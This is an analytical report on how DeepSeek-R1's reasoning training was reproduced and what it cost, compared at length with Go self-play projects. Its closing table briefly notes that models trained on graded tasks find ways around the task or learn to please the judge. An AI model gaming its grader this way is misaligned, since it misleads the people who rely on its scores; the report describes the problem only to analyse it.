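Together, the experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can combine steps the base model already knows into new procedures, but rarely supplies a missing fact or formula. Competition mathematics suits this training because the problems mostly require long combinations of standard techniques. DeepSeek-V3-Base had been trained on plenty of text about those techniques and could already solve 15.6% of the AIME problems on the first attempt. DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress with single answers and majority votes,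 which don't show how many more problems the base model would have solved in hundreds of attempts. It is therefore unknown how much of R1-Zero's ability came from the base model and how much from reinforcement learning.

### Open base models and the spread of the method

On this evidence, R1's method can spread only as far as good base models do. This was not much of an obstacle in January 2025, because several companies had released base models as open weights. Groups that could afford to run a model with about 660 billion parameters could start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, as R1-Zero had. Most could not, so they used smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family or Meta's Llama family. The companies that released these models had already paid for the pretraining, which few of the groups copying R1 could have afforded.

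Qwen was especially convenient for university groups, which could pick a size that fitted their hardware and start with a model that already had the knowledge and habits reinforcement learning depends on. Wu and colleagues describe a family that ranges from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, with some versions trained on up to 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-V3-Base. By June 2025 Qwen had become the standard choice for open research on RLVR, according to Shao and colleagues.

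Llama was less ready for this training, but the experiments on Countdown suggest that a developer can prepare a weaker base model with a modest number of sample solutions. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports significant accuracy gains across a diverse range of open base models, so the method does not depend on Qwen alone. The same paper maintains that the gains were "not merely reranking" of answers the models could already give, although Yue and colleagues used models from the same project to argue the opposite. Both sides agree that first attempts improved, which is enough for a group that wants a better model.

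Reasoning training spreads unevenly across subjects because it depends on what the base model has already learned. Any group can download a model with a good grounding in mathematics and improve it by training on questions whose answers can be checked automatically. In a specialised field such as atmospheric science, even a perfect automatic check may achieve little if the open models lack the relevant formulas. A group copying the method then has to add worked examples or more pretraining.

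Go required nothing similar, because self-play gives even a random program both wins and losses to learn from, whereas random text almost never contains the answer to a mathematics problem. Yue and colleagues note that language has vastly more possible actions than Go, and that without pretraining a model would hardly ever receive a reward. They add that starting from a pretrained model also tends to limit the search for solutions to those close to what the model already knows. AlphaZero did not start from a pretrained model, so it avoided this limitation.

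Leela Zero's volunteers had to use computing power to generate millions of self-play games and recreate knowledge that DeepMind's network already contained, whereas a group copying R1 could download a base model that already had most of the knowledge it needed. In this respect, open base models made reasoning training faster to copy than self-play, but they also made the copiers dependent on the few companies that released them. DeepMind kept its networks private, but that did not stop others from training their own from the rules of Go. If Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek had kept their base models private, DeepSeek's published recipe would have been useful mainly to organisations that could pretrain a strong model of their own.

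## What open reproductions achieved after DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights but withheld its training code and most of its training data. Outsiders could try to reproduce it by running reinforcement learning on an open base model, as DeepSeek had done for R1-Zero, or by distilling R1, which meant training a smaller model to imitate solutions R1 had written. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the projects of the first few months and treated both as replication. But only reinforcement learning tests whether DeepSeek's method works for other teams, because distillation requires a strong model that someone has already trained.

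### Reinforcement learning on open models

The simplest reproductions were small. TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on a number puzzle. SimpleRL, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, trained a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters on 8,000 problems. Such demonstrations soon cost almost nothing. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), a February progress report on the company's own reproduction, mentions that a tool called Unsloth could run GRPO on models of up to 15 billion parameters in 15 gigabytes of graphics memory, little enough for Google's free Colab service.

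These runs show that rewarding correct answers improves a small model on the problems it trains on. They are weak evidence that outsiders could reach R1-Zero's level. Most also used Qwen models, whose gains can be partly explained by other factors.

Two Chinese companies, StepFun and ByteDance, worked with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Base, which has 32 billion parameters. StepFun's project was Open-Reasoner-Zero. Hu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, used PPO, the older algorithm, with simple rule-based rewards, and left out the KL term that keeps a model close to a reference copy. With both of PPO's discount settings at 1, as in this project, the advantage of each token is

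A = (final reward) − (reward the value model predicts at that point)

In Hu and colleagues' PPO training, every token in a correct answer gets credit for the result, however early it came, but tokens get less credit where the value model already predicted success. They report that scores and answer lengths grew with training, as they had for R1-Zero. TinyZero and SimpleRL also used PPO, so groups outside DeepSeek confirmed that the effect does not depend on GRPO.

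ByteDance's project, DAPO, used a modified version of GRPO. lewtun (2025), of Hugging Face, lists the main changes in *Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*. DAPO dropped the KL term and ignored answers that hit the length limit. It also let a good answer become up to 1.28 times as likely before clipping took effect, while keeping the lower limit for bad answers at 0.8. ByteDance rewrote its 17,000 training problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a checking program is very unlikely to misread.

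The table gives the starting points of the main projects, mostly from the survey by Zhang and colleagues.

| Project | Developer | Starting model | Training problems | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | UC Berkeley | Qwen2.5-3B-Base | Number puzzles | PPO |
| SimpleRL | HKUST | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 | PPO |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Xiaomi | Xiaomi's own 7B base model | 130,000 | GRPO |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | StepFun | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 129,000 | PPO |
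| DAPO | ByteDance | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 17,000 | Modified GRPO |
| DeepScaleR | Agentica Project | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model | 40,000 | GRPO |

None of the 15 reinforcement learning projects in the survey started from a model with more than 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion, about 21 times as many. DeepSeek-V3-Base uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, so a 32-billion-parameter model does nearly as much computation per token. The smaller model has far less room, however, to store what it learned in pretraining.

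The scores were also well below R1-Zero's 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. In April 2025, *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) reported that a model with about 7 billion parameters had set a record for open R1-Zero-style replications, at 43.3%. Using models of up to 32 billion parameters, the projects of early 2025 thus reproduced the effect DeepSeek had described, but not R1-Zero itself.

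Some of the better results came from combining the two routes. DeepScaleR applied reinforcement learning to the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, which had already learned to write long chains of thought by imitating R1. StepFun did the same with DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled model. According to the project's page, *Open Reasoner Zero* (2025), this raised the model's score from 69.7% to 75.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 49.1% to 60.0% on the 2025 exam. Its 2024 score beat the 72.6% of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model. These models are useful, but their results cannot show that R1-Zero's method works without R1, because R1 supplied much of their initial ability.

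Ai2's Olmo 3, released in late 2025, is more open than any of these projects. Ai2 trained its own base model and published the full training data, so another group could in principle rerun every stage, including pretraining. K2 Think V2's full datasets are also public. Outsiders can download R1's base model but cannot check or repeat how DeepSeek produced it.

### Distillation from R1

DeepSeek trained its six distilled models on 800,000 examples, of which 600,000 were reasoning problems and the rest were tasks such as writing. It did not release these examples, so other groups had to generate new solutions with R1. They collected questions with known answers, ran R1 on them, and kept the solutions that passed a check. A model can be trained to imitate these solutions with ordinary training on text, without a reward or repeated sampling.

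The next table covers models with 32 billion parameters. The scores are from Zhang and colleagues, except DeepSeek's 2025 score, which comes from *Open Reasoner Zero*.

| Project | Training examples | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 72.6% | 60.0% |
| AM | 1.4 million | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 72.7% | – |
| Light-R1 | 76,000, then 3,600 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 73.0% | 64.3% |
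| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 68.0% | 49.3% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.3% | – |
| LIMO | 817 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 57.1% | 44.5% |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 56.7% | 50.0% |

Light-R1 matched DeepSeek's own distilled model using about a tenth as many training examples. Its developers began with a million mathematics problems and had DeepScaleR's small model attempt them. They gave R1 only the problems that the small model usually got wrong, and kept one correct solution for each. A second round of training used about 3,000 problems that were still hard for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model and that R1 solved only some of the time.

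Light-R1's lead of 0.4 points on the 2024 exam is meaningless, because it amounts to about an eighth of one problem, and Hugging Face measured 69.7% instead of 72.6% when it tested DeepSeek's model itself. Light-R1 also started from a better model. DeepSeek and AM trained plain base models, while the other projects in the table used Qwen's Instruct version, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions and which Zhang and colleagues consider stronger. However, Light-R1 kept its lead on the 2025 exam, which took place after R1's release. Of these projects, only Light-R1 and LIMO explicitly reported removing test questions from their training data. Light-R1's developers found that several other datasets, including OpenThoughts and Hugging Face's, contained some of the questions from MATH-500. There is therefore good evidence that outsiders equalled DeepSeek's distilled model in mathematics,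 but the evidence is weaker in other subjects because Light-R1 trained only on mathematics.

s1 and LIMO tested how few training examples would be enough. s1 used 1,000 questions chosen for difficulty, variety and quality. Google's Gemini wrote the solutions for the original version, and R1 wrote those for the later s1K-1.1. Hugging Face reports that the original model beat o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. It was helped by budget forcing, which adds the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop, so that it reasons for longer. LIMO used 817 solutions, some by human experts and some by models including R1.

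These small sets produced most of the improvement, but Light-R1 scored about 16 points higher than either model on the 2024 exam. The counts also leave out the work of selecting the questions. s1 started with 59,000 questions, and LIMO filtered tens of millions of problems with another Qwen model. Later reproductions can skip that work by reusing the finished datasets.

DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base by distillation and, separately, by reinforcement learning alone, and as lewtun notes, reinforcement learning did worse. A rough comparison between smaller models suggests the same. At about 7 billion parameters, the record for reinforcement learning is 43.3%, well below the 55.5% that DeepSeek reported for its distilled model of that size and also below the 50.8% that Hugging Face measured for the same model.

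One likely reason is that R1 can provide solutions that the smaller model would almost never find on its own. A group with a modest base model therefore gets better results by imitating R1 than by repeating R1-Zero's training. This works only if someone else provides a stronger model with visible reasoning, as DeepSeek did with R1. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning.

### Open-R1: one step of three

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, launched the most prominent attempt to reproduce the whole of R1 about a week after its release. According to Kowatek's *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version* (2025), the team hoped to finish within a few weeks and could use a cluster of 768 Nvidia H100 graphics processors. The project's page, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), sets out three steps:

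1. Reproduce DeepSeek's distilled models by having R1 write a large, high-quality set of solutions.
2. Reproduce the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, which would probably require large new collections of problems.
3. Take a base model through several stages of training to a finished reasoning model, as DeepSeek had done for R1.

Hugging Face published the first large result, OpenR1-Math-220k, on 10 February 2025, three weeks after R1's release. It contains about 220,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by R1. To build it, Hugging Face had R1 write 800,000 solutions to 400,000 problems on 512 H100s. A checking program accepted at least one solution for 55% of the problems. Some of the rest failed because the known answer was missing or in a form the program could not read, so Hugging Face had a Llama model compare the answers in some of the rejected material, which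 recovered another 28,000 problems.

Hugging Face's processors each generated 15 solutions an hour at first and 25 after a software change. At those rates, generating 800,000 solutions takes between 32,000 and 53,000 processor-hours. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that costs about $64,000 to $107,000, not including training. Generating 1,000 solutions, the number in s1's dataset, would take 40 to 67 processor-hours and cost roughly $80 to $130, not including the cost of selecting the questions.

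Hugging Face trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the better part of the set and announced that it matched DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Hugging Face's model scored 90.6% on MATH-500 against 91.6% for DeepSeek's, and the two tied on the first half of the 2025 AIME. On the 2024 AIME it scored 36.7% against 43.3%, a difference of two problems. But DeepSeek had reported 55.5% for its model on that test, and Hugging Face later measured 50.8% by averaging 64 answers to each problem, so the February figure of 43.3% had been too low. Given how noisy the comparison was, the claim of a match was generous.

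In March the team added 100,000 solutions by R1 to 10,000 programming-contest problems. It reported that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on these solutions outperformed R1 on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. A distilled model can therefore outperform the model that produced its training data in a narrow field, although all the distilled models in the table above scored below R1's 79.8% on the 2024 AIME.

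Hugging Face declared the first step complete on 26 May 2025, 126 days after R1's release. By then it had put together 350,000 checked solutions in mathematics, programming and science. Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* describes the model trained on them, which went through the whole set five times on eight processors. The comparison with DeepSeek's distilled model was now much more solid:

| Test | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek's distilled 7B model |
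|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| MATH-500 | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.4% | 37.4% |

Hugging Face reproduced one of DeepSeek's six distilled models, a small one. Unlike DeepSeek, it published the data, code and training logs, so anyone with an eight-processor server can repeat the training.

The second step went much less smoothly. In late March 2025 lewtun set the goal of matching the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning alone, and began with experiments on Qwen2.5-7B. The team soon found a serious bug in the reward: the checking program could not parse known answers as simple as "6", and it gave the model full marks whenever parsing failed. Because every answer to those questions earned the same reward, the model learned nothing from them. A fixed check is easy to describe,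 but anyone reproducing the work still has to write a program that recognises the same answer in many different forms.

Even with the bug fixed, training was unstable. With standard settings, the model's answers suddenly became extremely long partway through. The team used the same small weight on the KL term as DeepSeek, 0.001, but had to update the reference copy every 100 steps instead of every 400. Dropping the KL term worked better. Ignoring unfinished answers, as DAPO did, also helped a great deal. Training four times on each batch of answers made learning about 1.5 times faster but also made the model write gibberish on some problems.

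The format reward also caused problems. The model could not learn the strict version, and a more lenient version made training unstable when it counted as much as correctness. A weight of a quarter to a half worked well. DeepSeek had weighted the two rewards equally for R1-Zero, but that setting did not carry over to a smaller model and different software.

By 11 April the rewards were rising steadily, but the model's scores on AIME and MATH-500 rose and then fell. Removing the easier training problems reduced the decline. When the model trained on DAPO's 17,000 competition problems, rewards and test scores improved together. This was encouraging, but the model had only 7 billion parameters, and lewtun's log has no later entries.

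In May 2026 Hugging Face still described Open-R1 as a work in progress, but the latest news on the project's page was the completion of the first step a year earlier. Hugging Face has not announced a finished reproduction of R1-Zero or R1. Much of the project's value came from how others used its parts. StepFun attempted the second step with Open-Reasoner-Zero, and took most of the 72,000 problems it added to the training set from OpenR1-Math-220k, a dataset from Open-R1's first step.

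### What counts as a reproduction

Go programmers borrowed from one another too. Leela Zero's volunteers were still generating games when Facebook released ELF OpenGo's trained network. In the forum thread *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*, a Go player reported that somebody had converted the network to Leela Zero's format, and that the project had scheduled a match between the two networks on volunteers' computers. The conversion was possible because the two programs' networks were compatible. Bugs had slowed the first 10% to 15% of Leela Zero's training, but at various points it later trained on games generated with the stronger ELF networks, and Wu thinks this probably helped it learn faster.

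Facebook later made borrowing even easier by releasing all 20 million games from ELF's self-play and 1,500 intermediate versions of the model (*FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights*, 2019).

Learning from ELF OpenGo's games resembles distillation from R1, since in both cases a program learns from the output of a stronger one. But ELF OpenGo was itself a reproduction of DeepMind's work, and none of its games came from DeepMind's network. Light-R1 and the distilled model from Open-R1 learned directly from R1, the system whose abilities they were trying to reproduce.

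Leela Zero also kept learning from its own games, and its last networks were much stronger than ELF's, although they were twice as deep as ELF's. Most of the distillation projects stopped once their model had imitated R1's solutions. StepFun's 14-billion-parameter model is more like Leela Zero, because it first learned from R1 and then improved through reinforcement learning.

Using another project's data also makes a copy seem to have taken less computation than it did. Wu left ELF's games out of his estimate for Leela Zero because he did not try to work out how much computation the games had taken. Developers of a distilled model likewise understate its computation when they count their own processors but not the training of R1.

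ELF OpenGo and KataGo are full reproductions. Both started from random parameters, learned only from their own games, and became stronger than the best human players. An equivalent reproduction of R1-Zero would train a model of the same size by reinforcement learning and reach a similar score. None of the R1 projects that Zhang and colleagues surveyed did this. Open-Reasoner-Zero used the most similar method, but on a model about a twentieth of the size. Light-R1 and OpenR1-Distill-7B came closest to matching DeepSeek's results, but they reproduced its distilled models and needed R1 to do it.

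Outsiders also had less reason to repeat R1's full training than Go programmers had to repeat AlphaGo Zero's. A research group learned more per dollar from experiments on small models than from rebuilding a model that was already free. The lack of a full rerun is therefore only weak evidence that one would have been difficult.

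## What a copy cost

The reproductions of R1 in early 2025 were cheap largely because they were small. Repeating a leading lab's training at full scale costs far more, and the first estimate for AlphaGo Zero made doing so look hopeless.

### The 1,700-year estimate

Two days after the AlphaGo Zero paper came out, Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, a message to a mailing list for Go programmers, reported how fast DeepMind's larger network would run on a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card sold to gamers. The card evaluated positions in batches of eight, and 2,000 batches took 93 seconds. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, with about one evaluation per simulation. A move therefore took 200 batches, or 9.3 seconds, where DeepMind's machine needed 0.4. DeepMind's program had played 29 million games, and Pascutto assumed 200 moves in each:

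29,000,000 × 200 × 9.3 seconds ≈ 54 billion seconds ≈ 1,700 years

He expected perhaps 10 volunteers, which meant 170 years, or 80 with a lot of luck, which still meant 20 years. He asked the other programmers to tell him he had missed a factor of 100 somewhere.

One suggestion was to use a network with half as many layers and half as many channels (the features each layer computes), which would run about eight times faster. Pascutto added that 400 simulations per move might be enough, which would make the process another four times faster. Together these changes would cut the estimated computing time from 1,700 years to about 53. He also pointed out that a larger network could later learn from the smaller one's games, so starting small would waste nothing. Leela Zero followed this plan.

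The 1,700-year estimate also applies only to the stronger of two AlphaGo Zero versions. The other trained for three days and, according to *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), a programmer's blog post, played 4.9 million games with a network half as deep. By Pascutto's method, that run would take about 145 years on one card.

Playing games takes up nearly all of this time. Pascutto's card could have made 1,000 adjustments to the network in about four and a half hours, but the 400-game match to test the result would have taken eight and a half days.

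### From 5,000 chips to fewer than 30

DeepMind got around the problem by generating AlphaZero's games on 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Wu puts the Go run at 41 TPU-years (one TPU-year is one chip running for a year). That corresponds to three days on 5,000 chips, but DeepMind has published two other durations. The 2017 paper gives 34 hours, or 19 TPU-years. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gives 13 days, which is 178 TPU-years with the same 5,000 chips, the number VentureBeat lists for the later version.

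Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, noticed that the number of games had also risen, from 21 million to 140 million, and asked whether one of the figures was a typo. The later figures are more consistent with each other. They allow 40 chip-seconds per game. If every game ran on one chip, that is exactly enough for 200 moves at DeepMind's stated 0.2 seconds per move, while the earlier figures allow only about 146 moves. Wu's figure of 41 TPU-years may therefore be much too low.

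ELF OpenGo's computing time is clearer. Facebook used 2,000 of Nvidia's V100 data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) to play the games. Wu counts the 13 to 14 days up to the final network, which makes 74 GPU-years. KataGo overtook it in 19 days with about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years. The comparison is fair because both projects used the same kind of chip, and KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the GPU time.

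Two differences account for most of the saving. KataGo played 4.2 million games to ELF's 20 million, about a fifth as many. ELF also ran 1,600 simulations for every move, whereas KataGo searched thoroughly on only a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest, averaging about 400 simulations per move after the first two days. Together, these differences account for a factor of 19. The remaining factor of just under three must come from other differences, such as faster software, smaller boards in some games and smaller networks early on, as KataGo's network grew to the size of ELF's only after a week.

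Training on fewer games, each played with less compute, would normally produce a weaker program. To find out what had compensated, Wu ran shorter training runs, each without one technique, and measured how much more training each needed to reach the same strength.

| Technique | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | 1.65 |
| Giving each part of the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60 |
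| Supplying Go-specific facts, such as which stones are open to capture | 1.55 |
| Searching thoroughly on only some moves | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Making the search try unlikely moves, then leaving the bad ones out of the training target | 1.25 |

Predicting ownership helps because knowing only who won gives the network very little information about a whole game. If a player lost by misjudging one corner, the ownership map shows the network which one.

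The six factors multiply to about 9. The four general techniques account for a factor of 3.6, and the two that depend on Go account for a factor of 2.6. Wu thinks 9 is too low because the benefit of several techniques was still growing when the test runs stopped after two days. He suspects that differences in infrastructure explain some of the rest, but he could not afford to rebuild ELF's system to check.

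Wu had shown that ELF's level could be reached with little compute, but the KataGo project then used far more to surpass it. Wang and colleagues give 6,730 GPU-days for the project's third major run, 13 times as much as the 19-day run. They estimate that the latest network they studied, which volunteers helped to train, had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days, more than half of what Facebook had used.

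### What DeepSeek spent on R1

DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour. The figures for R1 come from *DeepSeek-R1*, and Epoch AI calculated the pretraining figure from DeepSeek's report on the base model.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the base model | 2,660,000 | $5.3 million |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
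| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The last three stages add up to 147,000 hours and $294,000. Pretraining took 18 times as much. The $294,000 is therefore the price of turning a strong base model into a reasoning model, and a company starting from nothing would have had to pay about $5.6 million.

Epoch AI found no sign that DeepSeek had understated the cost of pretraining, as some people suspected. Given the size of the model and the amount of text, the reported hours imply that the chips ran at about 23% of their theoretical speed, which is unimpressive and suggests that the run could have been cheaper. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* mentions outside estimates of tens of millions to several hundred million dollars for the base model. The higher estimates probably include more than the final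 run.

There is plenty more to count, since neither the $294,000 nor the $5.3 million includes:

- failed runs, such as DeepSeek's attempts at tree search and process rewards
- smaller trial models, including the one with 30 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on A100s, an older Nvidia chip
- the salaries of the researchers and engineers
- the purchase of hardware, which an owner pays for whether or not the chips are busy

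DeepSeek has not published what its experiments cost, but another project suggests how total computing might compare with the final runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to develop a training recipe, including 100,000 for the longest run. If DeepSeek also used four times as many GPU-hours in total as in its final runs, R1 cost about $1.2 million on top of the base model. That ratio may be too high for DeepSeek, because the study's purpose was to compare recipes.

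The Go figures have the same gap. Wu's ten test runs lasted two days each, so if they ran on as many processors as the main run, together they used about as much compute as the main run did. Facebook's 74 GPU-years do not include training its earlier ELF network, the one that beat the professionals.

### Converting chips into operations and dollars

One chip can do in a year what takes another several years. AlphaGo Zero's longer run would take 1,700 years on Pascutto's gaming card but 620 or fewer on a TPU. Chips also suit different tasks. For AlphaZero, DeepMind used first-generation TPUs to play games and other chips to adjust the network. Silver and colleagues considered a first-generation TPU roughly as fast at running a network as Nvidia's Titan V, but warned that the two designs are not directly comparable. The Titan V is built around the same processor as the V100. On that basis,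 41 TPU-years and 74 GPU-years are at least of the same order of magnitude.

Counting arithmetic operations allows a better comparison with R1. In the network that ELF and AlphaZero used, evaluating one position takes about 17 billion additions and multiplications. *ELF OpenGo* gives 20 million games and 1,600 simulations per move. At 200 moves per game, and after subtracting Wu's allowance of 20% for positions the program had already evaluated, the total is about 9 × 10²² operations.

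The operation count for R1-Zero is based on the 5.3 million answers it generated in training. Epoch AI estimates eight operations per token for each of the 37 billion parameters in use, and an average of about 4,000 tokens per answer. Answers became longer late in training, so the table includes averages of up to 10,000 tokens.

| Run | Operations | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 3 × 10²³ | $9 million to $35 million |
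| AlphaZero, Go only | 6 × 10²² to 4 × 10²³ | $1 million to $10 million |
| ELF OpenGo | 9 × 10²² | $1.9 million |
| KataGo, 19-day run | 2 × 10²¹ | $37,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, pretraining | 3 × 10²⁴ | $5.3 million |
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | 6 × 10²¹ to 2 × 10²² | $202,000 |

The dollar figures use prices from different years. The TPU price is $6.50 an hour, which the blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* gives as Google's rate in March 2018. That rate may not suit the older chips DeepMind used. The V100 price in the table is an assumed $3 an hour. The blog post's estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero also assumes each game occupied all four TPUs in a machine. If one chip per game was enough, as AlphaZero's figures suggest, the cost falls to about $9 million.

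R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took fewer operations than ELF OpenGo's self-play and probably cost about a tenth as much. The comparison reverses when pretraining is included, because training DeepSeek's base model took over 30 times as many operations as training ELF.

Before DeepSeek disclosed its settings, Epoch AI estimated that training R1-Zero took 6 × 10²³ operations. It assumed that each training step used 65,536 answers, as in some of DeepSeek's earlier work, but the true number was 512. Yet Epoch AI's estimate of about $1 million for all of R1's reasoning training was only three to four times too high. DeepSeek's chips must therefore have done much less work per hour than Epoch AI expected, running at perhaps 1% to 3% of their theoretical speed.

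Waiting for long answers to finish probably explains much of this. A language model generates one token at a time, and DeepSeek's service produced about 50 a second at the time. At that speed, an answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes, and the batch can't finish before its longest answer does. DeepSeek generated 650 batches in 198 hours, or one every 18 minutes. A follower could save money just by keeping the chips busier. Khatri and colleagues kept theirs busier by having some processors continue generating answers while others updated the model.

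### How the reasoning stage has grown

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that all developers were still spending little on this kind of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) quotes him as writing that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains". He called this a "crossover point" and expected companies to raise spending quickly to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

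Companies were already increasing the compute they used for reasoning training. OpenAI showed a graph in which o3 had ten times as much training compute as o1. Epoch AI argues that the graph must refer to the reasoning stage alone, because its earliest point has less than a thousandth of o3's compute and still scores around 25% on the AIME math exam. A model with so little total training would be unlikely to score that high. Khatri and colleagues describe a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

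Budgets outside the leading companies varied enormously in 2025:

- Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, with 14 billion parameters, went through only 90 steps of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates under 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundredth of 1% of what pretraining took.
- Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 hours on H100 chips, nearly as many hours as R1. Epoch AI converts this to about 1.5 × 10²³ operations by assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their top speed. If they spent as much time waiting as DeepSeek's did, the true figure is far lower.
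- Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 hours on GB200s, which are newer and faster chips. R1-Zero had taken about as many hours with a model more than 80 times as large.

Microsoft had first distilled Phi-4-reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia had first distilled Llama-Nemotron from R1, so neither budget covers the whole cost.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what o1's reasoning stage cost. If it cost about as much as R1's, a stage ten times as expensive would cost around $3 million, still less than DeepSeek paid for pretraining. Another tenfold increase would bring the cost to $29 million, and a third would bring it to $294 million, within the range Amodei expected. o1's stage probably cost more than R1's, since Epoch AI thinks o1 is a larger model.

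Reasoning compute cannot keep growing tenfold every few months. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that at that rate it would catch up with the largest training runs of any kind within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was then growing about fourfold a year. Developers might run short of suitable hard problems even sooner.

The gains from each increase also shrink. Khatri and colleagues found that a model's success rate on new problems of the same kind, R, follows an S-shaped curve as the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, C, increases:

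R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed to achieve half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B = 1, a model trained with a tenth of C_mid gets 9% of the possible gain. Ten times more compute brings it to 50%, another tenfold increase to 91%, and the next to only 99%. Developers who start low on the curve see large improvements for little money, as Amodei described. The curve applies to one model and one set of questions, so a developer near the ceiling can still get better results by changing either.

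The recipe affects the ceiling too. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the network's final layer with more precise numbers, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. A follower who missed that detail could not make up for it by training for longer. But followers can now spot a poor recipe with fairly little compute, because they can predict the rest of a run from its early part. Khatri and colleagues used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run to correctly forecast the result at 100,000.

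A better base model also reduces the cost of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that a much larger model in the same study overtook the 8-billion-parameter model after a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, though the larger model had cost more to pretrain.

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, is more pessimistic about further growth. From OpenAI's published results, he calculates that a developer needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the improvement from using 100 times more computation on each answer. In his view, the large increases in training were possible only because they started from a very low base, and they will soon become impractical. Developers would then have to rely on longer answers, which cost money every time somebody uses the model, even if the company copied the training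 cheaply.

### Whether the first copy was cheap because it was early

R1's reasoning stage was cheap partly because of the method, with its automatic checks and strong base model. Neither advantage disappears as budgets grow.

But DeepSeek also had little spending to match. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's lead over GPT-4o to a new training method rather than to much more training compute, so a competitor that worked out the method could catch up without a large budget. *The promise of reasoning models*, which Epoch AI published soon after R1's release, predicted that this would not last. At the time, Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning had cost roughly $1 million, while leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pretraining one model. It expected those laboratories to raise their reinforcement learning budgets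 by a few orders of magnitude.

Matching the leader was therefore cheap mostly because of the timing. In January 2025, $294,000 and a good base model were enough to match the best reasoning model on sale. If o3's reasoning stage took ten times as much compute as o1's, matching o3 the same way a few months later would have cost millions of dollars, unless the follower had a more efficient training method or could train on another model's outputs.

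Matching R1 should keep getting cheaper, as matching ELF OpenGo did. But KataGo's later runs were much larger, which suggests that keeping up with the leader will not get cheaper in the same way.

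## Where answers cannot be checked cheaply

R1's reasoning training was cheap partly because a program could score the answers. Most paid work has no such check. The table ranks six kinds of task by how well developers can check the answers.

| Task | What provides the reward | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | The rules of the game | Almost nothing | Training covers only the positions that self-play produces |
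| Mathematics with a final answer | Comparison with the known answer | Almost nothing | Faulty reasoning can reach the right answer |
| Short programs | Tests | Computing time to run the code | Tests can miss faults |
| Written proofs | A model trained on experts' marks | Many readings by a large model | The judge overlooks errors or invents them |
| Long software and computer tasks | A grading program in a purpose-built environment | Typically $200 to $2,000 to create each task | The model finds a way around the task |
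| Writing and advice | A model that judges answers, often with a checklist | At least one reading by a model per answer | The model learns to please the judge |

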